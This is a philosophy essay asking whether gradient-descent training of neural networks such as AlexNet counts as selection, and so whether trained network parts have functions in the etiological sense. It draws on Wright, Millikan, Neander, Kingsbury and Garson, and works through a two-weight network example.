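# Does gradient-based training count as selection? Etiological theories of function and trained neural networks

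## What etiological theories claim and what gradient descent does

According to an etiological theory of function, a thing's function, or what it is for, depends on the history that explains why the thing is there. Philosophers of biology developed these theories for traits such as hearts, wings and zebra stripes. In the leading versions, the history must be one of selection: a trait has its function because natural selection, or some process enough like it, favoured the trait for one of its effects. Artificial neural networks are a harder case. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights with an automatic procedure, gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the errors of a single network and adjusts all its weights slightly to reduce them. Whether such a history can give functions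 to the network's parts depends on what selection is and whether functions need it at all.

The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, holds 96 small grids of weights. The program slides each grid across a photograph, covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at a time. At every patch, it multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same position and adds up the products. If a grid has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right that balance them, an evenly lit patch gives a sum near zero, while a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives a large one. Many of AlexNet's grids came out of training in roughly this form, at various angles, and so detect edges. Nobody wrote edge detection into the program, and the weights started as small random numbers. This raises the question of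 whether detecting edges is the function of such a grid or only something it does.

The same distinction applies to organs. A heart pumps blood and makes throbbing sounds, but only the pumping is its function. In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher Justin Garson illustrates the etiological answer with a windscreen wiper. A wiper's capacity to clear water explains why the manufacturer put it on the car, so clearing water is its function and squeaking is not. A heart has no manufacturer, so something else has to explain why it is there. An edge-detecting grid in AlexNet fits neither case neatly, because the network's makers wanted a program that labels photographs, but none of them put the edge detectors in.

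### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The modern debate starts from an article that Larry Wright published in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes most of the work of the following twenty years as refinement of Wright's idea, even where the people doing the refining would have denied it. Wright's analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), has two clauses. The function of X is Z when:

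(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Clause (a) separates functions from accidental uses. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. Clause (b) excludes a subtler case from physiology. Oxygen is in the bloodstream because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is how the oxygen gets there rather than a consequence of its being there, so under this clause binding is not oxygen's function.

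Clause (a) explains today's stripes by the effects of earlier stripes. Garson gives the standard account in a recent article. Stripes deterred biting flies in the past, striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones because of it, and that is part of why zebras have stripes now. This answers the objection that deterring flies can't explain why zebras have stripes, since stripes deter flies only once a zebra has them.

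Wright wanted one formula for both organs and artefacts, but its breadth allows counterexamples. Christopher Boorse (1976) described a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the scientist notices it, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it, and the escape of gas is a consequence of the leak's being there. Both clauses of Wright's formula hold, so it implies that the function of the leak is to let out gas. This is absurd, because a leak in a hose isn't for anything.

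Godfrey-Smith's version, adapted from Boorse, involves no people. A small rock in a stream props up a larger rock, and the current would wash the small rock away if it did not. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock, and holding up the larger rock is a consequence of its being there. By Wright's formula, the small rock has a function too.

### Adding selection

Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in a 1991 article, each developed a theory that avoids these cases by requiring a more specific kind of history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of Millikan's definition. An item has F as a function if (1) it arose as a copy of earlier items, or as a copy of a copy, (2) those earlier items actually did F, partly because of the properties that were copied, and (3) the item exists because they did F. Millikan adds a second route,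 by which the product of a device with its own function can inherit a function from that device. The leak fails the first condition because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that let out gas, and the small rock fails it because it is not a copy of earlier rocks.

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, ties function directly to natural selection: a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her full definition, which Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, reproduces, speaks of an item X belonging to an organism O. The function of X is to do whatever items of X's type did that satisfies two conditions:

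- it contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors, which is their success in passing on genes, counting the copies of those genes that their relatives carry;
- it caused natural selection to favour the genotype, the genetic make-up, of which X is the bodily expression.

According to the selected-effects theory in its original, biological form, the heart's function is to pump blood. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped better had more surviving descendants, and the genes behind those hearts spread for that reason. Ancestral hearts also throbbed audibly, but the noise did nothing to spread the genes, so the throbbing is a side effect.

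Neander's definition, taken literally, excludes AlexNet, since a grid of weights has no genotype and AlexNet has no ancestors in the relevant sense. Few people would be satisfied with that, because the definition is worded for organisms and the idea behind it may well apply more widely. Millikan applies her own definition to words, customs and learned behaviours as well as organs. Garson's statement of the traditional theory allows for natural selection "or some comparable selection process", and most of the dispute about trained networks is about what counts as comparable. Garson's own theory, defended at length in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016), is more permissive than Millikan's or Neander's, because he thinks that lasting longer than others in a population can substitute for copying.

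Millikan and Neander also disagree about what sort of definition they are giving, and this affects how anyone can argue about a new case. An old complaint against selection-based theories is that William Harvey knew the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like "water is H2O". It is meant to pick out the thing in nature behind our talk of functions, not to analyse what people have in mind. Neander thinks it is a mistake to rest the theory's defence on rejecting conceptual analysis. If Millikan is right, engineers finding it natural to say that a grid is for detecting edges is weak evidence that it has that function. The answer would depend on whether training and natural selection are the same kind of process underneath.

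### Malfunction

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on history. A part's function is whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump, for example, because its pumping helps to explain how an animal gets oxygen to its tissues. By this standard the edge-detecting grids clearly have functions, because they contribute to AlexNet's capacity to label photographs.

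Cummins's account does not allow for malfunction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function, rather than failing at it. Cummins accepts this result, but most people want to say that something is wrong with the heart. Millikan gives the example of a defective can opener that won't open a can however hard you force it. It is still for opening cans, which is why we call it a can opener. She also thinks Cummins's notion covers too much, since clouds function as producers of rain in the water cycle but have no purpose.

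Etiological theories easily explain how a heart can malfunction, because they distinguish what it is for, which depends on what earlier hearts did, from whether it can do that now, which depends on its present condition. Cummins's account runs the two together. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, properties that a thing has because of its past and keeps through later changes. A thing malfunctions when its present state doesn't let it do what its history made it for. Malfunction can even be common. Kingsbury points out that most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is what they are for.

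Suppose someone sets half the weights of an edge-detecting grid in AlexNet to zero, and it stops responding to edges. If detecting edges was the grid's function in this sense, the grid is now broken. Otherwise, its behavior has simply changed, and we can call that a failure only because we wanted the program to work.

Etiological theories also have a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Millikan asks the reader to imagine a molecule-for-molecule double of himself that comes together by cosmic accident. The double's heart pumps as well as the original, but by her definition pumping is not its function, because it lacks the right sort of history. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of the real thing without being it. She adds that nothing so complex has ever existed without the right history. That was a reasonable claim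 in 1989, but trained networks make it less secure, because they are intricate and well fitted to their tasks, and whether they have the right sort of history is in dispute.

### Weights, loss and the gradient

Training begins with a network that performs badly. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how AlexNet was trained. The training program takes a photograph from a set of labelled examples and feeds it to the network, which computes a probability for each of 1000 categories. The program compares this output with the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to another photograph. Over many repetitions, the network becomes more likely to give the correct category its highest probability.

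The comparison produces a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. Zero usually means no error, and larger numbers mean larger errors. Once the photograph and its label are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so improving the network means finding weights that give a lower loss. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and trying combinations at random would take far too long.

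Calculus gives a shortcut. For each weight one can work out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while every other weight stayed put. A slope of 3 means that raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.003. A negative slope means that raising the weight would lower the loss. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, one per weight, and the update rule uses it like this:

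new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher loss, and the aim is to lower it. Engineers choose the learning rate, a small number that controls the length of the step. Gradient descent is the repeated use of this rule. Every weight moves at every step unless its slope is zero, and weights with steeper slopes move further.

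### A network with two weights

The whole procedure fits on a page if the network is small enough. Take one with two weights, w1 and w2, and two inputs, x1 and x2:

output = w1·x1 + w2·x2

This is the same multiply-and-add that AlexNet's grids perform, with two numbers in place of a patch of pixels. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, the output the network should produce. The loss is half the squared error, where the error is output minus target. The half simplifies the slopes. The learning rate is 0.1, and both weights start at 0.

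With weights (0, 0) the output is 0, the error is −5 and the loss is ½ × 25 = 12.5. For this loss the slope for each weight is the error times the input that the weight multiplies:

slope for w1 = −5 × 1 = −5

slope for w2 = −5 × 2 = −10

One can check the first by hand. Raise w1 from 0 to 0.01 and the output becomes 0.01, the error −4.99 and the loss about 12.45, a drop of 0.05, or five times the change in the weight. So the gradient is (−5, −10), and the update rule gives

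new weights = (0, 0) − 0.1 × (−5, −10) = (0.5, 1.0)

The output is now 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 2.5. The error has gone from −5 to −2.5 and the loss from 12.5 to 3.125. Each later step repeats the calculation from the new weights.

| Step | w1 | w2 | Output | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 0.781 |
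| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 | −0.625 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1.875 | 4.6875 | −0.3125 | 0.049 |

The error halves at each step. A step changes w1 by −0.1 × error × 1 and w2 by −0.1 × error × 2, so the output changes by −0.1 × error × (1² + 2²), which is minus half the error. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls to a quarter of its previous value. The weights converge to (1, 2), where the output is exactly 5. A learning rate of 0.2 would have reached these weights in a single step, and any rate above 0.4 would have made the error grow.

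Any pair with w1 + 2·w2 = 5 answers the example perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (3, 1). Gradient descent ended up near (1, 2) because it started from (0, 0) and every step pointed in the same direction. Starting from (3, 0), it would have approached (3.4, 0.8). So the final weights depend on the starting point as well as on the errors during training.

There was only one network throughout. The computer held two numbers, calculated two slopes from the network's error and inputs, and overwrote the old numbers with new ones. No network with a higher w1 ran, so the slope for w1 was not a comparison between rivals, although "the loss would fall if w1 were a little higher" can sound like one. Nothing copied the network with weights (0.5, 1.0), and no network with weights (0.4, 1.1) competed with it and lost.

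On Millikan's and Neander's accounts, the leak in the hose has no function because it does not descend from earlier leaks that spread by letting out gas. A network under gradient descent is likewise a single thing with no line of copies behind it, so the definitions that rule out the leak may also rule out the network's parts. The cases differ in a way that may matter. The leak stays as it was by luck, while the weights move at every step in whatever direction reduces the error, and the training program exists to make them do so. If someone drew a network's weights at random and they happened to come out as (1, 2), that network would behave the same as the trained one but would not have this history. The trained network has more of a history than the leak does, but whether it is the right kind is a further question.

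### Layers, and the kinds of training

Real networks are larger than the two-weight network and have layers, where the outputs of one set of weights become the inputs of the next. An edge-detecting grid in the first layer of AlexNet is seven layers before the final answer and affects the loss through all the layers in between. Backpropagation is the method for calculating the slopes of its weights. If one more weight, v, is added after the two-weight network, the final output is v × (w1·x1 + w2·x2). The slope for w1 is then error × v × x1, and the slope for w2 is error × v × x2. Both contain error × v, so the program computes that product once and uses it for both weights. In a deep network it does this layer by layer from the last back to the first, multiplying slopes as it goes. A single backward pass gives the slope of every weight and takes not much more computation than running the network.

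Backpropagation computes the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to change the weights. Neither tests one part against another. An early weight changes according to how the loss depends on it given the current values of all the later weights, which change in the same step. In practice the training program averages the gradient over a batch of examples, 128 photographs in AlexNet's case, because the best change for one photograph may be bad for another. An edge detector in the first layer results from a very large number of these averaged changes.

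The examples and the loss vary with the kind of training. Next-word pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The network receives passages of existing text, which supply the right answer for each prediction, and gradient descent lowers a loss that measures how badly the network predicted each next word. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output and receives a reward, a number that rates the result without giving the right answer, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

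### What depends on the answer

Researchers who study the internals of trained networks look for circuits, groups of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation, and they naturally describe a circuit by what it is for. If training history can ground functions, such a description can be true or false in the same way as a claim about the heart's function. A circuit may have several effects, one of which may explain why training left it as it is. If training history can't ground functions, the description is shorthand for what the circuit currently contributes, as in Cummins's account, and which effect it picks out depends on the capacity the researcher wants to explain.

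What counts as a failure also changes. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a circuit that responds to green texture raises the probability of "cow". The network then mislabels a cow on a beach, which is a failure relative to what the engineers wanted. But if the circuit's function comes from its training history, that function may well be to respond to green texture. In that case the circuit worked perfectly on the beach, and the fault would lie with the training set. Whether a part has broken down or has done its job in the wrong setting matters to anyone who has to fix the network, and the engineers' intentions alone do not settle it.

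Function also bears on meaning. Butlin suggests that some pattern of activity in AlexNet may go with pictures of pandas. If that pattern also appears in response to a black-and-white dog, the network may have made a mistake about the dog, or the pattern may simply go with some dogs as well as pandas. Calling it a mistake requires a standard that the pattern has failed to meet. Kingsbury discusses teleosemantics, a family of theories that takes this standard from functions, so that a belief has the content it has because of what it is for. On such a theory, a network whose parts have no functions has no parts that represent anything, correctly or incorrectly.

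The largest claims concern the goals of a whole system. In Butlin's view, functions and goals both subject a system to a standard, but in different ways. A heart has a function but no goals, and he thinks the same is true of AlexNet, which performs the function of classifying images without being an agent. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do have goals, because of the kind of history they went through. His argument builds on the idea that a history of learning can set standards much as a history of natural selection can. Someone who denies this could still say, based on what a system does now, that it behaves as if it had a goal. But they could not appeal to its training to say that it really has that goal, or that it has failed when it does something else.

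## The view that changing a single network is not selection

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights of a single network, without making it compete with another. On one view, training therefore isn't selection, because selection needs at least two things to choose between. If that is right, and if functions come only from selection, the edge detectors in AlexNet don't have functions in the way that hearts do, however useful they are.

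Biologists use "selection" for processes in which nobody chooses anything, so the everyday meaning of the word can't settle the matter. That takes a definition general enough to cover natural selection and its possible relatives. *A general account of selection* (2001), by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, defines selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction makes replication differential. Hull, Langman and Glenn meant the definition to cover biological evolution, the immune system and learned behaviour. In other words, the items that get copied differ from one another, the differences affect how they fare, and those that fare better leave more copies, which then go through the same process.

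A network in training interacts with an environment of a sort, because it receives examples and its errors on them change it. It is less clear whether anything in the process replicates, and even less clear what could replicate *more* than something else.

### A set of individuals that vary

Twelve years earlier, Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, worked out a similar scheme for a different purpose. Scientists in several fields had borrowed Darwin's idea to explain how one thing comes to fit another. Darden and Cain tried to describe what these explanations share, so that scientists could apply the same scheme to new problems. The table shows the main steps for two of their own cases, and the last column attempts to apply them to gradient descent.

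| Step | Peppered moths | Antibody-producing cells | A network under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of individuals exists | Moths in a wood | White blood cells | One network |
| They vary in some property | Some are dark, some light | They have different binding sites | There is nothing for it to differ from |
| Their environment has a critical factor | Sooty trees, hunting birds | An invading substance | The training example |
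| They interact with it differently | Birds miss more of the dark moths | Some cells bind the invader | The network gives one output |
| Some benefit and others suffer | Dark moths survive more often | Cells that bind become active, the rest do not | There are no winners or losers |
| More reproduction may follow | Dark moths leave more offspring | Active cells multiply | New weights overwrite the old |

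The fourth step can occur without the fifth. Darden and Cain imagine toads with tongues of different lengths. The toads with longer tongues catch insects from further away, so the toads interact differently with their surroundings. But if there are plenty of insects, every toad eats enough and none has an advantage. So variation does not guarantee selection, even when it affects behaviour.

Gradient descent fails at the first two rows, much earlier than the toads do. This matters because Darden and Cain say only that reproduction *may* follow in the last row, and they suggest that theories without it might be called "election" instead. They also consider widening the last step to "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement" to include Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain. In that theory, groups of neurons that respond well to a signal become stronger but do not multiply. Someone who wanted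 to count training as selection could therefore avoid the copying requirement by using Darden and Cain's definition instead of the one given by Hull and his co-authors. But both definitions require a set of individuals that vary. One might look for such a set among the parts of a network, as Edelman did in the brain, but claiming that the parts undergo selection is different from claiming that the network itself does.

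Darden and Cain also describe the rival kind of theory, which they call instructive, and it fits gradient descent much better. In an instructive theory, no set of variants exists before the environment acts. Some mechanism takes instructions from the environment and uses them to build the adapted form directly, which avoids wasting variants that don't fit.

Their main example comes from immunology. Biologists wanted to know how the body can make antibodies that fit a great many different foreign substances. In 1940 Linus Pauling proposed that the foreign substance acts as a template on which the antibody takes shape. In the 1950s Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed instead that the body makes a wide range of antibodies before any foreign substance arrives. In Burnet's version, each cell makes one type of antibody, and a foreign substance activates the cells whose antibodies happen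 to fit it, which then multiply. Pauling's theory was instructive and Burnet's was selective. The two were incompatible, and later findings about how cells make proteins ruled out Pauling's.

In the two-weight network from the previous section, the training example enters directly into the calculation of each weight change. The second weight moves twice as far as the first because its input is twice as large. If the inputs had been 2 and 1, the weights would have moved in a different direction. This process is much closer to Pauling's template than to Burnet's cells. Darden and Cain remark that biologists have rarely found a working mechanism for an instructive theory, but backpropagation is one for neural networks.

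Immunologists used the distinction between training and selection decades before anyone built AlexNet. They needed it to tell apart two theories with different consequences, so it was not invented to exclude machines.

### Rocks, and what counts as a copy

In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury starts from Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition of selection, with one change. "Replication" suggests a very faithful copy, and she thinks looser inheritance is enough, since children only partly resemble their parents. But she still requires some kind of inheritance, and uses rocks to explain why.

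Suppose the rocks on a beach vary in hardness, and the waves grind the soft ones into sand sooner than the hard ones. After long enough, most of the remaining rocks are hard, and they are still there because they are hard. Yet nobody would say that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting the waves. Kingsbury calls this a one-shot sorting process. It has variation and it has winners and losers, but no rock is hard because hardness helped an earlier rock to leave descendants. If rocks had offspring and passed on their hardness, and if hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, then a rock's hardness could have a function. (Garson, who thinks that lasting longer can be enough, has to deal with the rocks in another way.)

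To apply this outside biology, one has to know what counts as a copy. Kingsbury proposes three conditions for calling one thing, B, a copy of another, A:

1. B resembles A in at least some respects;
2. B exists because of A;
3. some of the resemblance depends on A, so that B would have lacked a shared property if A had lacked it.

She offers these as necessary conditions for being a copy and doesn't claim they are sufficient. For instance, last week's food gave her the energy to get this week's food. The two may well meet all three conditions, but this week's food isn't a descendant of last week's.

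Successive states of a network seem to meet them too. Take the first two states of the two-weight network, (0, 0) and (0.5, 1.0). The update rule computes the new weights from the old ones, so the earlier state is a cause of the later one. They also share the property that the second weight is exactly twice the first. Every step changes w2 by twice as much as w1, so the quantity 2·w1 − w2 stays at its starting value throughout training, which here is 0. If the network had started at (3, 0), the quantity would have been 6 at the start, and still 6 after one step, at (3.2, 0.4), and after every later step. A later state has this property only because the earlier one had it, as the third condition requires.

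Later states inherit the value of 2·w1 − w2 exactly, but this value has no effect on the loss, because the network's output on this example depends only on w1 + 2·w2. The error does affect the loss, and later states inherit it too, but more loosely, since each error is half the one before.

There is reason to doubt this result. A rock on Tuesday resembles the same rock on Monday, exists because of it, and would not be hard if Monday's rock had been soft. If that were enough for copying, every rock would be a descendant of its earlier self, which Kingsbury plainly doesn't mean. Her conditions probably need a fourth, that B is a separate thing from A and not just A at a later time. It isn't obvious whether the network with weights (0.5, 1.0) is a new network or the old one with new weights. The computer overwrote the old numbers, which suggests a single thing that changed. Even if we treat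 each state as the offspring of the one before, the resulting lineage has only one network in each generation.

### Can a lineage of one undergo selection?

In such a lineage each network leaves exactly one successor, so replication can't be differential, and on the definition of Hull and his co-authors there is no selection. In a population of one, the frequency of every type is either 0 or 100 per cent, and it changes only when an offspring differs from its parent. All the change therefore comes from how offspring arise rather than from some doing better than others.

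One could reply that the network's old state is the rival, and that the new state outcompeted it by having a lower loss. The network with weights (0.5, 1.0) had a loss of 3.125, and it replaced the network with weights (0, 0), which had a loss of 12.5.

But the program replaces the old weights whether or not the new ones are better. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first step takes the weights from (0, 0) to (2.5, 5). The output is then 12.5 where the target is 5, and the loss rises from 12.5 to 28.125. The program still overwrites the old weights, because the update rule doesn't compare the two losses. A sensible learning rate makes improvement likely by affecting what the new weights will be, not whether they replace the old ones.

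The same network could instead be trained by a program that copies it, changes the copy's weights at random, runs both, and keeps whichever has the lower loss. Starting from (0, 0), the program might first try (0.3, −0.2). The output is −0.1 and the loss is about 13, which is worse than 12.5, so the program discards the copy. Next it tries (−0.1, 0.4), which gives an output of 0.7 and a loss of about 9.2, so it keeps the copy and discards the original. Only one network survives each round, as in gradient descent, but gradient descent produces only one candidate, while this program chooses between two based on how well each does. A lineage with one survivor per generation can therefore undergo selection, provided that each generation has more than one candidate.

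The existence of other networks doesn't make the training of a single network selection. Darden and Cain quote the philosopher Elliott Sober on two populations at opposite sides of the universe. Even if one ends up with more offspring than the other, they are not part of the same selection process, because no common cause acts on both. Two networks training on unconnected computers are in much the same position, since neither one's success affects the other's weights. Engineers may later keep one and delete the other, but that selection is between finished networks and doesn't explain what gradient descent did in either.

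### Admitting pupils and teaching them

The geneticist Richard Lewontin distinguished two kinds of change, and his distinction helps to classify training. In variational change, a group changes because its members fare differently, even if no member ever changes. When birds eat the light moths in a wood and the dark ones breed, the moth population becomes darker although no individual moth has darkened. In transformational change, a group changes because each member does, as when a cluster of stars grows older because every star in it grows older.

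Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, follows Lewontin in concluding that the growth of organisms isn't the evolution of a population. He gives the example of two lizards, one carrying gene A and the other gene B. If the first grows fat while the second grows thin, there are more cells containing A and fewer containing B. But biologists count lizards, not cells, and there is still one lizard of each type. A weight that goes from 0 to 0.5 during training looks like growth in this sense.

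The best-known illustration is in an earlier book of Sober's, *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Every child in a classroom can read at the level of a third-grader (age eight or nine). The school might have tested children and admitted only those who could already read that well, or the children might have arrived reading less well and then been taught. Both processes would produce the same reading level, but the test would do so by excluding weaker readers without changing any child, while teaching would improve the children's reading, so no one would have to be turned away.

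Training looks like teaching, because the same network is there from start to finish and changes in response to its mistakes. The two-weight network gives 0 when the answer is 5, receives a correction, gives 2.5, receives a smaller correction, and so on. One could instead get a network by admission test, drawing pairs of weights at random and rejecting all those with a loss above 0.05. That procedure might eventually produce (0.9375, 1.875), the same weights that gradient descent reached in four steps. The two networks would behave identically, but they would have come about in very different ways, and etiological theories are about how things came to be there.

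By Kingsbury's standard, the admission test is not enough for functions either. Like the beach, it only sorts, since the children who get in do not go on to produce more readers like themselves. Natural selection involves both rivals and copying, whereas the admission test has only rivals and gradient descent has at most copying.

The classroom example also raises a problem for anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about function. Sober held that the admission test explains why the class contains only good readers but not why any particular child reads well. The teaching explains that. By the same reasoning, natural selection explains why the population is full of animals with efficient hearts, but not why this animal has one. Gradient descent, however, does explain why this network has these weights. If functions depend on why a thing is the way it is, a history of teaching seems to be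 a better explanation than a history of selection, so it is odd that it should count for less. A defender of the view can answer that function requires selection in particular, however good the other explanation may be. That needs a separate argument, because the classroom example gives good reason to think that training isn't selection but very little reason to think that only selection gives functions.

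### What follows for human learning

Anyone who argues that trained networks lack functions because training is more like teaching than selection must also accept that much of what happens in human minds lacks functions, because people learn by being taught too.

Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* is most useful here, although it does not discuss neural networks. It concerns a problem for teleosemantics, which needs beliefs to have functions. Some of our tendencies to form beliefs, such as the tendency to believe that a growling dog is dangerous, are old enough for natural selection to have shaped them. Beliefs about protons are too new for that. The philosopher David Papineau suggested that learning is a kind of selection, which could give functions to these newer beliefs. Kingsbury goes through the kinds of learning to see whether this is true.

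In operant conditioning, an animal tries several behaviours with different results, and the ones with good results become more frequent. A pigeon in a box with a button that releases food at first does all sorts of things, such as scratching the floor and occasionally pecking the button. Pecking brings food and scratching does not, so over time the pigeon pecks more and scratches less. Kingsbury allows that this may well be selection. The pigeon tries the alternatives, which the two-weight network never does. Some reinforcement learning comes closer to the pigeon, because the system produces several outputs and receives a reward for each.

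Papineau's example of the same process in people is a child learning the word "blue". The child says it when pointing at blue things, adults respond warmly, and the tendency to think and speak that way becomes fixed. Kingsbury points out that infants can already tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could reward them for naming one, so the rewards could fix at most a belief about the word. She doubts even that, because children pick up words without this sort of feedback, and Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's book on language discredited the idea that they learn them by conditioning.

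She then constructs the most favourable case she can think of. A gardener wants to grow good tomatoes and starts with two hypotheses, that variety A will thrive in the soil as it is and that variety B will. B does badly, so the gardener drops that hypothesis. A does better but not well enough, so the gardener tries two modified hypotheses, that A will thrive in more acid soil and that it will thrive in less acid soil. A does better in the more acid soil and worse in the less acid soil. The gardener modifies the successful hypothesis again, predicting that A will thrive in acid soil with added nutrients, and this time the tomatoes are good. After a few more seasons, this last hypothesis has become a belief.

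This looks like a family tree in which the hypotheses that the gardener throws out leave no offspring, but the winning hypothesis leaves none either. Hypotheses reproduce by giving rise to modified versions of themselves, and the gardener has no reason to modify the winner. It has only survived, as the hard rocks did. The final weights of a trained network are in a similar position, since they stay as they are once training stops.

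Perhaps the things that reproduce are the yearly plantings, or the occasions on which the gardener recalls the idea. These continue after the rival ideas have gone. But one year's planting doesn't seem to cause the next year's. Both come from the gardener's standing belief, much as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without either being the other's parent. On the other hand, a mother's heart doesn't directly cause her child's heart, and if anything counts as a lineage, hearts do. Kingsbury leaves the question open. Trial-and-error learning may sometimes be selection, but even that is plausible only in a carefully arranged example. A real gardener might reasonably suspect that variety B would do well in better soil and go back to it, which would break the lineage.

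Most learning isn't like this anyway. Someone reads that Paris is the capital of France and believes it from then on. They forget the typeface and the sentence's position on the page, so they sort some information, but they need never have considered Lyon or Marseille. Kingsbury says that learning this way is definitely not a selection process. It is also the human case most like next-word pretraining, in which a network receives the sentence and gradient descent makes "Paris" a more probable continuation.

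Papineau could instead argue that we acquire concepts by selection, and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts that make them up. Some psychologists describe concept learning as selective. On their account, an infant starts with many possible ways to classify things, and experience fixes some of them while the rest disappear. Kingsbury replies that nothing multiplies in this process, so it may only be sorting. She also argues that even if concepts had functions, beliefs would not get functions from them. If a blade, cog and handle from other devices accidentally fell together into something that opens cans, each part would still have a function, but the whole would not. By the same reasoning, a circuit in a network would not get a function from the combined functions of its weights.

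Kingsbury concludes that some learning is selection but much of it isn't, so the theory that beliefs get their functions from being selected during learning fails as a general theory. She openly accepts this consequence for human learning. Papineau can't accept it so easily, because his account of new beliefs depends on learning being selection. A reader who is certain that learned beliefs have functions of their own may take Kingsbury's conclusion as a reason to reject the definition of selection that led to it.

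This view still allows learned things to have functions, whether in a brain or in a network. Kingsbury denies that most beliefs get functions *directly*, from a selection process of their own. She leaves open Millikan's alternative, on which natural selection gave functions to the mechanisms that produce beliefs, and beliefs have derived proper functions because those mechanisms made them. She also accepts that design can give a thing a function. But the view does imply that if either the belief about Paris or the circuit that makes "Paris" a likely next word has a function, it did not get that function by being selected over a rival.

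## Garson's view that differential retention is enough

Kingsbury holds that a selection process requires some items to do better than others and to leave copies of themselves. Garson thinks that functions require only that some items do better than their rivals. On his generalized selected-effects theory, a connection in the brain can acquire a new function by outlasting other connections, even if it never copies itself. Gradient descent seemed to lack both rivals and copying. If Garson is right, only the apparent lack of rivals is a reason to deny that it can produce functions.

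Garson defines a trait's function as an activity that contributed, within a population, to either of the following:

- the trait's differential reproduction, so that it left more copies than the alternatives did;
- the trait's differential retention, so that it lasted longer than the alternatives did.

The first clause is the traditional selected-effects theory, and the second is Garson's addition.

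### Why copying might not matter

Garson addresses his argument to people who already accept a selected-effects theory, usually because it separates what a trait is for from what it happens to do, shows how a trait's effects can help to explain why the trait exists, and allows for malfunction. None of this depends on copying. If a trait outlasted its rivals because of something it did, that effect helps to explain why the trait is still there, its other effects are accidents, and the trait can malfunction by losing the ability to produce that effect. Anyone who gives functions to copied traits for these reasons should give them to retained traits too.

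Many selected-effects theorists allow that trial-and-error learning, like that of Kingsbury's pigeon, can give a behaviour a function. Millikan regards each repetition of the behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the animal keeps one disposition at the expense of others. On that description nothing is copied, so Millikan would have to say that the behaviour has only a derived proper function, inherited from the mechanism that produced it. On Garson's theory, the behaviour has a function of its own under either description.

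Garson takes no position on whether what happens in brains resembles natural selection closely enough to count as a form of it. So one could accept Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition of selection, agree that connections in the brain don't meet it, and still accept Garson's theory of function.

Garson's argument works only if the traditional theory has no other support. A referee for the journal suggested that it might have some, because evolutionary biologists may sometimes mean only that something evolved by natural selection when they call it a function. Garson concedes that this would favour the traditional theory, but replies that its main defenders have not relied on the point and that other philosophers dispute the claim about usage. A better reason to require copying is that the requirement excludes Kingsbury's rocks, and much of the debate about Garson's theory concerns whether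 he can exclude them another way.

### How the brain selects among synapses

Synapses are the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. They don't reproduce, but they can grow stronger, weaken or disappear. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes how selection among them typically works:

1. Neurons form more synapses than the brain will keep. They do so largely at random, because activity does not yet affect which connections form.
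2. The neurons become active, and some synapses carry more signals than others.
3. The busier synapses become stronger and drive out their rivals, which weaken and withdraw.
4. New synapses form, and the cycle begins again.

Repeated selection can increase the total number of synapses if more growth follows each round of elimination. This answers the critics' objection that selection should make the number fall, when in the human brain it rises between birth and puberty.

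*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) quotes an example from a 2019 book by Garson. A neuron in an octopus fires at the sight of a crab. It has synapses onto two other neurons, one of which triggers attack and the other retreat. The synapses are equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat. It attacks, the crab fights back, and the pain inhibits the synapse that led to the attack. Next time the octopus will probably retreat. Garson concludes that the other synapse has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs.

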